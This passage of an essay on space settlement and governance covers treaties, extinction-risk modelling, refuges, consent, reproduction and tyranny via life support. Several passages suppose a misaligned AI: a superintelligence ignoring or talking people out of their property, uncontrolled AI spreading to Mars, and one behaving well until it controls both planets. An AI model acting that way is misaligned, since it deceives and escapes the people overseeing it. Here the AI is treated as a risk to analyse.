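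The US Constitution has lasted unusually long, however. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) and found that they typically last less than 20 years. A durable constitution can also preserve injustice. The US Constitution protected slavery until 1865, and it took a civil war to change that. *Carving up the future* raises the concern that powerful groups will settle the terms of the far future in a hurry, with poor knowledge and outdated morals. For these reasons, some people would rather wait. 80,000 Hours accepts this as a strong objection to enacting space law now, but considers it a much weaker objection to careful research on the subject.

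Agreement might be easier on remote questions than on urgent ones. A particular country is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive to a given date, so it should care less about its own share of distant stars and can be more generous. 80,000 Hours makes this argument but admits that the historical record may not support it. The Moon Agreement is evidence against the argument, since the major space powers refused to join even though lunar mining was still a distant prospect.

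A dominant power could also ignore any treaty it had signed. A treaty restrains a state mainly when other states can punish a breach, and nobody could punish an actor with eight-ninths of the solar system's industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse's partial answer is that if international law clearly forbade exclusive grabs, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. The leader would be vulnerable early on, when its machines in space still depended on Earth for launches, spare parts and customers. The rule would therefore have to define a breach that others could spot at that stage, such as a claim above a fixed size.

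States could also try using AI systems to enforce a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine "treaty bots" that would do this in ways both sides could verify. Such a treaty might bind even a power that had outgrown all its rivals, but nobody can yet verify an advanced AI's behaviour well enough to rely on a treaty bot. The treaty might also stay in force after both sides had come to regret it.

The most basic objection is that a superintelligence may not care who owns what. Property depends on someone being willing and able to defend it. Spanish conquerors took the Aztecs' gold even though the Aztecs owned it, and an AI with its own goals would have no more reason to respect people's claims to galaxies. Several such AIs might respect one another's property while ignoring ours. Even an AI that always obeyed contracts could probably persuade people to sign their claims away.

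How much the choice of rule matters depends on what the AI is built to do. If it pursues goals that conflict with human interests, no allocation rule will help. If it cares about human welfare in general, it might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was switched on. Existing property is most likely to survive if the AI does what its operators ask within the law, because governments and companies would then keep their institutions and have a strong interest in preserving them. Early rules for space would matter most in that case, and they take little enough effort to justify some work on them even if that case is unlikely.

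80,000 Hours also thinks very capable AI could well arrive before anyone settles widely beyond Earth, and that it could undo earlier space agreements. It concludes that shaping AI may be more important than shaping space law. A rule on resources would then last only if the AI systems running the industry followed it. Diplomats at COPUOS might have less influence over who gets the stars than the people who decide which laws and instructions those systems obey. At present, most of those people work for a few companies.

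## Judging settlement as protection against human extinction

One of those companies, SpaceX, also wants to build cities on the Moon and Mars. Its founder, Elon Musk, gave his main reason in *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017). He argued that a disaster will eventually kill everyone if people stay on Earth, but that humanity could survive it by spreading to other planets. The physicist Stephen Hawking made a similar case in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018). Kovic, in *Risks of space colonization* (2021), calls settlement humanity's best chance of long-term survival but warns that it could do enormous harm. Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), argues that the greater danger is that such warnings will delay or prevent settlement.

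The argument has three premises:

- A self-sufficient settlement would survive some disasters that kill everyone on Earth.
- People can build one before such a disaster happens.
- The protection is worth its cost, compared with other ways of reducing the risk.

Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, sets out the survival premise more formally. An event can wipe out humanity only if it reaches every group of people, so it helps to have groups that the same event is unlikely to reach. He adds that no two places have independent risks for every kind of disaster. How much a settlement helps therefore depends on which disasters are likely.

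### Which disasters stop at Earth

| Threat | Does distance protect a settlement? | How the harm could still arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid strikes Earth | Almost completely | Supplies from Earth stop |
| Pandemic | Mostly, if the journey takes months | An infected traveller, or a deliberate release |
| Nuclear war | Partly | One side attacks the other's settlement |
| Hostile or uncontrolled AI | Very little | Radio signals, shared software, or machines that the AI sends |

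A space settlement protects humanity from extinction only if a disaster would otherwise kill everyone on Earth, and few asteroids could do that. The philosopher Ian Stoner, to whom Gottlieb responds in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, finds it hard to imagine an impact that would. He suggests that surviving one would take protection from the cold rather than a space programme. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century.

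The risk of an engineered pandemic is a better reason to settle Mars. Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that one will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. The trip to Mars takes six months or more, so most infections would become apparent before arrival. The Moon is only about three days away, so a lunar city would need a strict quarantine to get the same protection.

The smoke and cold that follow a nuclear war cannot reach Mars, and Gottlieb points out that a war on Earth need not spread there. But a settlement belonging to one of the warring countries might be a target. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, since some people would probably survive even a very large war. His highest estimate, 1 in 10, is for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human interests. These figures are informed guesses and include permanent collapse as well as extinction.

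### Why AI may reach both places

A common-cause risk is one that would destroy Earth's population and an off-world settlement together. *The Precipice* counts uncontrolled AI as one. Ord, quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, says that disease, war and tyranny are somewhat correlated between planets, whereas uncontrolled AGI is "almost completely correlated".

A settlement on Mars would protect humanity less against an AI than against a pandemic, most simply because an AI could reach it faster. An AI that can copy itself could transmit a copy by a signal that takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, while a virus would have to travel with a passenger. The AI could also send machines, which would not need air, food or a safe return. If its goals required energy and metal, it would have a reason to go where the settlers were, even if it did not aim to harm them.

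Settlers would also depend on AI more than people on Earth do. Richards, Cernev and colleagues, in *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence*, expect AI assistants to find and fix faults in air and water systems. They warn that a failed signal between a radiation monitor and an automatic shield could expose everyone on a space station to radiation. People on Earth could still breathe if every computer stopped, but settlers might have only a few hours or days to restart the air system by hand.

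Shared software could spread an accidental failure from one planet to another. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A settlement that installed updates from Earth automatically could receive the same fault minutes later. Its engineers could hold back each update until Earth had used it for six months, and run the air supply on two programs written by separate teams. These measures would stop many accidents, but not a flaw that stayed hidden for years or an AI that behaved well until it controlled both Earth and the settlement.

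*Space settlement and the time of perils* questions whether AI risk is as correlated between Earth and its settlements as Ord thinks. An AI can spread by transmission only if the receiver runs its code, and a settlement could refuse to run any code that arrived after contact with Earth became suspicious. This argument is good if the AI can only send messages, but weak if it controls rockets or if the settlement installed its software years earlier.

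Some AI disasters would stay on Earth. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, for example, distance would protect Mars about as well as against any other pandemic. How much settlement helps therefore depends partly on which kind of AI disaster is most likely. Gottlieb accepts that uncontrolled AI would probably reach every settlement, but replies that nobody expected settlement to remove every risk. Settlement would still reduce the risk from disasters that Earth and Mars do not share.

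### A calculation with two populations

A small model shows how large that part might be. Consider one century, and let

- c be the chance of a disaster that kills everyone on Earth and in the settlement,
- e be the chance of a disaster that kills everyone on Earth only, if no shared disaster happens,
- m be the chance that the settlement fails to carry on after Earth's population dies.

Humanity goes extinct if the shared disaster happens, or if Earth's own disaster happens and the settlement fails too:

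extinction risk = c + (1 − c) × e × m

With no settlement, m is 1. If c = 0.10 and e = 0.04, the extinction risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04, or 13.6 percent. A settlement with an even chance of carrying on (m = 0.5) cuts this to 11.8 percent. These inputs are illustrative, but c and e are close to Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, respectively.

The next table keeps e at 0.04 and changes the other two.

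| Shared risk c | No settlement (m = 1) | m = 0.9 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.02 | 5.9% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.10 | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.20 | 23.2% | 22.9% | 21.6% | 20.3% |

If nothing threatens both places, a settlement with a 50 percent chance of surviving without Earth halves the risk of extinction. If c, the chance of a catastrophe that destroys both, is 0.20, the same settlement reduces the risk by only about a fourteenth, and even one that is almost certain to survive without Earth leaves it above 20 percent. People who disagree about the value of settlement may therefore be disagreeing about how likely AI is to destroy both places.

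The failure chance m includes the years before the settlement can support itself. Suppose a disaster is equally likely in any year of the century and the settlement becomes self-sufficient after 70 years. Then m is at least 0.7 even if nothing goes wrong there afterwards, and the risk falls only to 12.5 percent. Gottlieb happens to use the same failure chance in an earlier paper, where he assumes a Mars colony has a 30 percent chance of success. He calls that estimate conservative but does not derive it from data.

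Settlement might also add to the risks. If building it sped up a race to build more capable AI, for example, and this raised c by about 1.8 percentage points, from 10 to 11.8 percent, the whole benefit would disappear. If settlement instead increased a danger that threatened only Earth, e would have to double, from 4 to 8 percent, to cancel the benefit, because the settlement would survive half of those disasters.

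The model considers only whether humans go extinct. By that measure, settlement would succeed if a disaster killed eight billion people and spared a thousand settlers, although hardly anyone on Earth would call that a success. For people alive now, preventing the disaster is worth far more than having a settlement that outlives them.

It also helps compare settlement with other ways to spend the money. Better control of AI that cut the shared risk from 10 to about 8 percent would lower the total risk as much as the settlement does, and would also protect people on Earth.

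### What self-sufficiency requires

Everything in the model depends on the settlement surviving after the last ship from Earth arrives. Published estimates of the smallest population that could survive this way differ by a factor of ten thousand because they measure different things.

The lowest estimates of how many settlers are needed concern inheritance or labour. *Computing the Minimal Crew for a Multi-Generational Space Journey* (2018), by Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi, simulates a voyage of 6,300 years and finds that 98 people could be enough if strict rules prevent close relatives from having children together. Jean-Marc Salotti's *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020) estimates 110 for Mars by comparing the hours that settlers can work with the hours they need to produce air, food, energy and tools. A larger group does better because one person looking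 after an air plant can serve many others. The Mars estimate depends heavily on how productive each worker is.

Cameron Smith's *Estimation of a Genetically Viable Population for Multigenerational Interstellar Voyaging* (2014) leaves a larger margin for bad luck. It recommends between 14,000 and 44,000 people to keep the population genetically healthy on a voyage of about 150 years. Gottlieb cites the astronomer Chris Impey's figure of 5,000 for long-term survival beyond Earth. In his 2017 paper, Musk estimates that a self-sustaining city would need about a million people and would take 40 to 100 years to achieve from the first ship.

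The gap between 110 and a million settlers is mostly due to industry. A settlement must replace everything that wears out or runs out, including pumps, seals, medicines and computer chips, as well as the machines that make them. Chips are particularly hard to make because a chip factory relies on specialised suppliers in many countries. They weigh little, so settlers could stockpile them. A 30-year supply might be enough if Earth became habitable again within that time and the settlers still had ships to return in, but it would not support them indefinitely.

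Robots could reduce the number of people a settlement needs, which is one reason settlement plans rely on them. But relying on robots also makes the settlement more dependent on software that could fail on both planets at once. If AI does enough of the work to cut the smallest workable population from a million to a thousand, m may go down while c goes up.

A study that Gottlieb cites estimates that building a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a hundred years. If self-sufficiency takes a million people, Mars would offer no protection this century. Water is a tighter limit on the Moon. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles*, a September 2026 study found that a lunar city of a million people would use up the Moon's known water in 2.4 years. With recycling as thorough as the International Space Station's, the water would last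 about a century.

**Closed life support.** Nobody has yet kept a community alive for a generation in a sealed habitat that recycles its air and water and grows its own food. NASA announced in 2023 that equipment on the International Space Station had recovered 98 percent of the crew's water, but the crew still gets its food from Earth. In 2017 and 2018, Chinese volunteers spent 370 days in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory in Beijing, growing much of their food and recycling nearly all their air and water. In an earlier American attempt, eight people lived in a sealed building, Biosphere 2, from 1991 to 1993. Oxygen fell from 21 percent to about 14, and the managers had to pump more in.

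NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 0.64 millisieverts of radiation a day on the surface of Mars, roughly a hundred times the natural background on Earth. An unshielded settler would reach NASA's career limit for astronauts, 600 millisieverts, in just over two and a half years. A few metres of soil overhead would block much of this radiation, so settlers would spend most of their lives underground or in buildings with thick roofs.

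**Reproduction.** Martian gravity is 38 percent of Earth's, and nobody knows whether people can carry a healthy pregnancy in it. Japanese researchers have grown mouse embryos on the space station for a few days and have produced healthy pups on Earth from freeze-dried sperm kept on the station for almost six years. These results are encouraging for the earliest stages of development, but they don't cover pregnancy, birth or childhood. Gottlieb suggests that parents could use a station in Martian orbit that rotates to imitate Earth's gravity. That might work biologically, but a settlement that relied on the station would die out if it lost it.

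### Where the plans stand in late 2026

No one has lived on the Moon for more than about three days, and no one has been to Mars. The most relevant recent progress is in transport. On 14 November 2026 SpaceX used its launch tower to catch the upper stage of its Starship rocket after 14 orbits, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026). It was the first such catch after an orbital flight. The booster, also meant to return, veered offshore and destroyed itself. Dinner (2026), in *Relive Starship's historic Flight 15 with our best photos from launch*, calls the catch historic, and it matters for cost because a reusable ship is much cheaper than a single-use one.

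SpaceX has not yet refuelled a Starship in orbit with its very cold propellants. The version that is to land NASA's astronauts on the Moon and SpaceX's plan for Mars both require this. A month before the catch, Jones (2026) reported in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that the rocket still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could carry out either mission.

Musk's timetable for settlement is much faster than progress so far. In July 2026 he said he hoped to send the first supplies to the Moon and Mars by the end of the year, people to both within five years, and tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten, according to TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图*. He expected a few thousand people on Mars in 10 to 12 years. A mission that misses an efficient launch window to Mars must wait about 26 months for the next one.

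SpaceX now plans to build on the Moon first. According to Infobae's *El video que hace real el sueño de Elon Musk* (2026), it wants robots to build lunar factories for its Starmind satellites, and Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, will prepare the ground on Mars. Kovac, in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, notes that Musk presented the factories to investors after SpaceX's launch business lost $542 million in a quarter. A lunar factory town may make commercial sense, but it would not be a refuge while its food and spare parts came from Earth.

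Musk also has a personal stake in the larger plan. Clubic reports that his pay package requires SpaceX to reach a market value of $7.5 trillion and to establish a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. This incentive gives him a reason to keep trying, but it is also a reason to discount the dates he gives.

Cost depends mostly on launch prices. Gottlieb gives about $54,500 per kilogram for the Space Shuttle and an ambitious target of $10 for Starship. Suppose a city of a million needs ten tonnes of people and goods for each resident. At the Shuttle's price, reaching low Earth orbit alone would cost $545 trillion, more than four times the world's yearly output. It would cost $10 trillion at $1,000 per kilogram and $100 billion at the target price. Going on to Mars would multiply these sums.

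Money spent on a space settlement need not come from other safety work. Gottlieb reports Ord's view that settlement inspires people and might enlarge the total budget for reducing existential risk. But a settlement would need funding for decades, and the United States cancelled its Apollo programme after six landings. *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (Gottlieb, 2022) examines why people put off such projects and leave the cost to others.

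### Whether settlement creates new dangers

The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes the most detailed case that settlement would do more harm than good. His *Dark Skies* (2020) argues that military uses of space have already made nuclear war more likely, and that colonies would bring many further threats. He wants people to treat large-scale expansion into space as a danger in its own right. He lists six main ways it could lead to catastrophe, and Gottlieb responds to each.

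| Deudney's concern | Gottlieb's reply |
|---|---|
| Settlements create new occasions for more violent war | This may be a real problem, but the comparison must be with the risk of war without settlement |
| Technology for moving asteroids becomes a weapon | Bases across the solar system could also deflect natural asteroids sooner |
| People escape limits on dangerous technology | AI is dangerous wherever it is, so distance gives settlers no reason to relax |
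| Closed habitats encourage tyranny | Earth may be the wrong standard for freedom in such a harsh place |
| Settlers become a different species, or hold alien values | People may alter themselves on Earth anyway |
| New technology brings unforeseen disasters | Partly true, but life there could still be worth living |

Asteroid weapons have attracted the most debate. Bowen, a specialist in space warfare, stresses in a review of the book that even a fairly small asteroid could destroy cities or alter the climate, and that someone could redirect one by accident as well as on purpose. The Space Review replies that asteroids are poor weapons and criticises Deudney for not comparing each threat with and without settlements.

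A rough calculation supports the reply for now. A push that changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second moves it about 315 km in a year, ignoring orbital effects that can increase the shift. A defender with 20 years' warning could move it by about one Earth radius, which might be enough to avoid a collision. An attacker using the same push to hit Earth with an asteroid due to miss by a million kilometres would have to wait about 3,000 years. Missiles are faster and much harder to detect in advance. But Deudney's concern becomes more serious as settlement succeeds, because the industry that a large settlement needs might also be able to push asteroids a thousand times harder, which would cut the wait to about three years.

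In the model, an asteroid attack on Earth would add to e, which would have to double to cancel the benefit of settlement. Weaker limits on AI would add to c, and an increase of less than two points in c would cancel the benefit. Gottlieb's answer about AI therefore matters most. His weaker argument is that settlers would have no reason to drop their restrictions because they would know that distance cannot protect them from a superintelligence. People on Earth also know that they share the risk, yet their companies still race one another. His stronger argument is that someone will probably develop superintelligence before or during settlement, so settlers would have few restrictions left to remove.

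The same point about timing weakens the case for settlement. If the dangerous period for AI comes in the next few decades, it will probably be over before any settlement can support itself. A hostile superintelligence would leave nobody to build the settlement, and a well-behaved one might build it in a fraction of the time it would otherwise take.

The philosopher Émile Torres gives a different reason to wait. *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018) predicts that distant settlements would develop different bodies, cultures and ideologies, and would have very destructive weapons. No government could police them over such distances. Each settlement would fear an attack from another, and so would have a reason to strike first. Torres concludes that every delay in colonising space is highly desirable. Ćirković finds this picture of a war of all against all largely unpersuasive.

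The strength of Torres's argument depends heavily on distance. Gottlieb uses Kevin Kohler's estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can hold together if a message takes up to about three months to arrive and an army up to about six. A message reaches Mars in minutes, and a ship can get there in about six months, although it may first have to wait up to 26 months for the planets to line up. Torres's argument is therefore fairly weak for Mars, where a government on Earth could negotiate easily but would be slow to send force. It is much stronger for settlements around other stars, where the number of possible conflicts also grows with each system that people settle.

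Gottlieb thinks people should probably settle space, but his view depends on moral and factual assumptions in which he has limited confidence. One is how much weight suffering should have relative to happiness. Someone who gives suffering far more weight might reject settlement even if it reduced the risk of extinction. A further question is whether settlers could freely consent to the living conditions. A New Atlantis reviewer of *Dark Skies* finds Deudney's arguments individually strong but thinks that together they would rule out almost any action or inaction.

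The objections remove much of the survival argument's urgency, but they do not defeat it. Gottlieb compares settlement to health insurance, which people have to buy before they fall ill. But insurance is worth buying only if it pays out, and for most of this century a Mars settlement probably could not save humanity from extinction.

### Refuges on Earth

A refuge on Earth would need to keep people alive only until the surface became safe again. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2015), Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra examine shelters underground, under water and in space. *Aquatic Refuges for Surviving a Global Catastrophe* (2017), by Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green, proposes converting nuclear submarines into refuges. Whole islands might serve as refuges from pandemics. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*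 (2020), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compare island countries and rank Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest.

Gottlieb objects that the real alternative to a space programme is a huge set of bunkers with supplies for thousands of years, which makes the choice less obvious than Stoner's joke about blankets suggests. But a refuge probably wouldn't need supplies for nearly so long. Cem Berk Senel and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fine dust from the impact that killed the dinosaurs stayed in the air for up to 15 years. At 0.6 kg of dry food per person per day, 500 people would need about 1,600 tonnes for 15 years, which one small cargo ship could carry. Even after such an impact, Earth would be far easier to live on than Mars, because people would have normal gravity and could filter the outside air.

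Mars does have some advantages over a bunker on Earth. People outside could find a bunker and force their way in, and a long-lasting engineered disease might still be on the surface when the bunker's supplies ran out. Distance would protect settlers on Mars from both. Gottlieb also argues that Mars could be a stepping stone to places even further from Earth's disasters, though expanding to them would raise Torres's worry about conflict again.

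In *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015), Nick Beckstead doubts that purpose-built shelters would help much. Many people already live in remote places or work in submarines and bunkers, and few disasters would kill all of them while sparing a shelter. Gottlieb cites this as a weakness of refuges compared with Mars. It also weakens the case for settling Mars, because the more survivors Earth would have anyway, the less often humanity would need a settlement.

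In the model, a refuge with a 50 percent chance of preserving humanity after an Earth-only disaster lowers the extinction risk to 11.8 percent, the same as the Mars settlement does. If the two failed independently, having both would lower the risk to 10.9 percent. The settlement would then reduce the risk by 0.9 percentage points, instead of the 1.8 it provides on its own, at a much higher price than the refuge. Neither would help against an AI that could reach both.

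A refuge could also show whether the settlement would work. Its crew could live for years behind sealed doors, repair their equipment without deliveries, and try running the air supply with the main software switched off. If a few hundred people could not manage this in Iceland, with help nearby, nobody should count on a few thousand managing it on Mars.

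## Judging whether and how people should settle

A settler on Mars who wanted to leave might have to wait years for a ship, whereas a volunteer in a sealed shelter in Iceland could walk out. A child born on Mars would never have volunteered. These differences affect whether people may settle other worlds, whether they ought to, and what conditions would make a settlement acceptable.

Treaty law permits settlement if a state authorises and supervises it and no state claims the land. Whether settlement is morally permissible is more disputed. In *Humans Should Not Colonize Mars* (2017), Ian Stoner argues that settlers would damage a place that scientists have barely begun to study, and that this is the wrong way to treat a wilderness. The main argument that people ought to settle is that it would protect humanity against extinction, but a Mars settlement probably could not do that for most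 of this century. Even if humanity had a duty to build a settlement, no particular person would have a duty to live in it. The protection would also require generations of births, so many of the people who bore its burdens would have had no say.

### Adults who cannot easily leave

Consent normally requires that people understand the risks, agree freely and can change their minds. Enthusiasm for going is poor evidence that people understand the risks. In 2013 Mars One, a Dutch organisation, invited volunteers for a one-way trip to Mars and claimed that more than 200,000 people applied. It went bankrupt in 2019 without having built a spacecraft.

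A settler who changed their mind would, at best, have to wait for a return window. Balistreri and Szocik (2026), in *Technologized Reproduction in Space*, add that genetic changes made for survival beyond Earth could prevent a return.

Adults could arguably accept this, as many emigrants to Australia did in the nineteenth century, although those emigrants could leave a bad employer and walk to the next town. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, and a contract that gave up every way out of a sealed habitat would come close to that. In *Should the colonisation of space be based on reproduction* (2022), Balistreri and Umbrello say that settlers should have a right to return, and that people born in space have an even stronger claim to one.

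A right to leave is of little use to settlers if no ship has room for them. If, for illustration, 5 percent of 1,000 settlers wanted to leave at each launch window, the operator would have to keep 50 seats free each time. Evacuating everyone would require 1,000 seats.

### Children born away from Earth

The unknown effects of Martian gravity on pregnancy add to the problem of consent. National Geographic's *Can Humans Get Pregnant in Space* (2026) describes an experiment at Adelaide University in which human, mouse and pig sperm swam through a small maze while a rotating device simulated weightlessness. The number that finished fell by 30 to 50 percent, and longer exposure slowed the growth of embryos. In an earlier experiment, rats spent the middle of pregnancy in orbit and gave birth on Earth. They had twice as many contractions as other rats, but their litters were about normal in size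 and weight. Both experiments concern weightlessness, so they are weak evidence about pregnancy on Mars, which has some gravity.

In *Should humans have babies in space*, Victor Cole (2023), a bioethicist in Singapore, argues that a birth in space would not be wrong in itself if research suggested that the child would have a life worth having. Without such research, it could be reckless, even if the parents regarded it as their own free choice. The research also raises an ethical problem, because a future child cannot accept the risks of a study as its mother can. The first human pregnancy on Mars would still be an experiment on a child, even if scientists had already raised several generations of mice in an orbiting centrifuge set to Martian gravity.

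Balistreri and Umbrello assume, for the sake of argument, that medicine solves all the physical problems, but they still object to having children in an early settlement. It would be small and isolated, with one overriding project, and would need nearly every child as a future crew member, so children would have little choice of work, interests or way of life. They argue that parents should give a child a reasonable chance of a good life, and that those who cannot should wait or have no children. They accept that adults may sacrifice their own opportunities to a mission, but think adults should not impose that sacrifice on someone else.

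One reply is that most children on Earth also grow up with limited choices. Balistreri and Umbrello concede that a child on Mars might have better food and medical care than many people alive today and take part in an unprecedented project.

A more difficult reply is based on the non-identity problem. If the parents had waited or stayed on Earth, they would have had a different child or none. The child born on Mars therefore cannot complain of being made worse off, unless life there is so bad that never existing would have been better.

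Balistreri and Umbrello answer with an example from the philosopher Julian Savulescu. A woman with rubella will have a deaf and blind child if she conceives now, and a different, healthy child if she waits three months. Most people think she should wait, although the first child would probably be glad to exist. If parents only had to give their child a life barely worth living, they could add one hardship after another and almost never do wrong.

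This answer counters the claim that such births are acceptable because they are harmless. It does not show that they wrong the child, because a choice can be irresponsible without making any particular person worse off. The standard of a "good life" is also vague, and somebody would have to apply it. If the settlement's management did, it could use a rule meant to protect children to forbid pregnancy.

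Settlers could also face pressure to have children. A settlement that existed to preserve humanity would need births, and Balistreri and Szocik warn that its planners might choose crew members partly because they intend to have children. Balistreri and Szocik would prefer settlers to reproduce only with embryos made in a laboratory and grown in artificial wombs. That would spare women the dangers of pregnancy far from a hospital. But no artificial womb has yet carried a human from embryo to birth, and a child born this way would still have to grow up in low gravity.

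Settlements would need to plan for births even if they banned them. Cole expects pregnancies, planned or not, if men and women live together on Mars for long enough. *It's time to think about human reproduction in space, scientists urge*, a February 2026 report on a study by nine specialists, notes that the space industry has no widely accepted standards for reproductive health.

### Whoever controls the air

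Everyone in a space settlement would depend on its machines for air. Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, argues that this dependence invites tyranny. In the abstract of *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008), he writes that the usual buffers against tyranny are absent or much weaker beyond Earth. People cannot flee to the hills or grow food in secret. According to a summary of his "problem of oxygen" on the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2024), a government that runs life support can enforce obedience by threatening to withdraw it.

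Cockell's *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* (2010) argues that great distances encourage settlements to isolate themselves and become self-sufficient, so outsiders would have less influence over how they treat people. Safety rules could also be oppressive, because officials have a good excuse to search rooms and restrict movement in a habitat where one careless person can kill everyone. Cockell fears that even the laws needed to protect freedom could become so extensive that they were a form of despotism.

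To break up monopolies, he calls in *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State* for many institutions that encourage economic and political competition, above all in oxygen production, and for a legal system to sustain them. He also wants engineers to consider liberty from the start. Ground Based Space Matters' *Freedom Engineering* (2021), written by a lawyer who worked on American launch regulations, reports his proposal that hazard analyses treat liberty as a standard factor.

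Engineers could give each settler a private oxygen reserve, so that nobody could suffocate a critic overnight by cutting off the supply. A person uses about 0.84 kg of oxygen a day, so a 30-day reserve would weigh about 25 kg, plus the tank and equipment to remove carbon dioxide. For 1,000 settlers, that is about 25 tonnes of oxygen. Neighbours would have a month to object, but the tanks would add a fire risk. Competing oxygen suppliers could be another safeguard, but a settlement of 50 people could hardly support three plants, and the suppliers might agree to refuse a troublesome customer.

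According to Space Settlement Progress' *Freedom Engineering in Space*, Cockell assumes that someone will attempt tyranny and designs against it, because outsiders would find it hard to free a settlement afterwards. Automation strengthens his case against the objection that rulers need workers too much to suffocate them, since rulers depend less on staff when machines run the plant.

If an AI ran the air supply, settlers would also need to know who may inspect, override or replace the AI. These questions are open, and no settlement exists in which to test the answers. Cockell's reasoning, applied here, suggests that no single supplier or official should hold all three powers. Settlers could keep air sensors that do not report through the AI, and valves they can work by hand.

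### Work where the employer controls the exit

The first people in space to depend on someone else for air may be employees. *Who gets to inherit the stars*, a 2026 article on space ethics, reports that Will Bruey, who founded the space manufacturer Varda, expects it to become cheaper within 15 to 20 years to send a "working-class human" to orbit for a month. The article also quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Blue Origin, who predicts instead that robots will do the work more cheaply and people will live in space mostly because they want to.

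If Bruey is right, employers will have unusual power over their staff. A 1930 international convention defines forced labour as work that people do under threat of a penalty and have not volunteered for. A miner on Mars may have signed up willingly, but if dismissal means losing housing and air, the miner can no longer realistically resign.

Debt could have the same effect. In a 2017 paper, Musk aimed for a ticket price of about $200,000, and he has since suggested loans for people who cannot pay. At 5 percent, the interest on a $200,000 loan would be $10,000 a year, so a settler who could repay only that much would never reduce the debt.

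Under the Outer Space Treaty, American jurisdiction would extend to the crew of any habitat on the US registry. SpaceX's terms of service for Starlink have described Mars as a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority, but a customer contract cannot override the treaty. Many national labour laws apply only within a country's borders unless legislators extend them, which could leave the crew without their protection. *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance* treats the growing power of a few owners over space activity as a reason to take such political questions seriously.

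Shipping offers a partial model. Under the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, shipowners must hold insurance or other security that pays to bring abandoned crews home. A settlement licence could require the same security before launch, and forbid employers to make a return seat conditional on repaying a debt. Enforcement would still matter, since unions counted more than 3,000 abandoned seafarers in 2024. Strikes would need a special rule, because air-plant workers who all stopped at once could kill their neighbours. These workers would need binding arbitration by someone the employer does not pay.

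### What people owe to other worlds

Settlers could also harm places where nobody lives. The international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR, 2026) publishes a planetary protection policy for limiting the biological contamination that spacecraft carry between worlds. The policy, which sorts missions into five categories, is voluntary, but states can use it to meet their treaty duty to avoid harmful contamination.

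| Category | Typical mission | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| I | Mercury, Io and some asteroids | Brief documentation |
| II | The Moon, Venus, comets and giant planets | Documentation; lunar landers also list certain organic materials |
| III | Flying past or orbiting Mars or an icy world | Limits on the chance of a crash or on microbes aboard |
| IV | Landing on Mars or an icy world | Strict limits on microbes |
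| V | Bringing material back to the Earth-Moon system | For Mars, containment until tests or sterilisation make it safe |

Starpath's rover would not need to be sterilised. Because it would land near the lunar south pole, COSPAR would ask for a list of all organic materials aboard that exceed 1 kg. Scientists who later found such compounds in the ice could then use the list to rule out the rover as their source.

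COSPAR limits an ordinary Mars lander to 500,000 bacterial spores. If the lander looks for living organisms or enters a region where microbes from Earth might multiply, the limit falls to 30, either on all its surfaces or only on the parts that touch the samples or the region. A human body carries tens of trillions of bacteria. Most are not the hardy spores COSPAR counts, but no crew could meet the standard set for robots. COSPAR accepts that habitats will leak, but says its planetary protection goals should not be relaxed for people. It recommends that robots examine any unfamiliar site first and that the crew's microbes be monitored throughout the mission.

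It also ranks the protection of Earth above every other aim in exploring Mars, and calls for a means of quarantining crews during and after the mission. That limits a settler's right to return. Someone with an unexplained infection might have to wait in isolation, so a plan should specify who makes that decision and how long the isolation can last.

COSPAR's policy protects scientific research on Mars more than Mars itself. It sets the period of special care at 50 years from each launch, compared with 1,000 years for icy worlds. If scientists finished searching Mars for life and found none, most of the policy's reasons for keeping the planet clean would no longer apply.

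In *Ethical Exploration and the Role of Planetary Protection in Disrupting Colonial Practices*, Tavares, Buckner and colleagues (2020) want a moral basis instead. They argue that microbes on another world would deserve consideration in their own right, and that people may have obligations even to life that has yet to evolve there. Critics can reply that microbes feel nothing and that people kill millions of them by washing. But a separate origin of life could be valuable even if individual microbes have no rights, much as a language matters although no single word does. That argument would be weaker if Martian microbes were related to life on Earth because meteorites had carried life between the planets.

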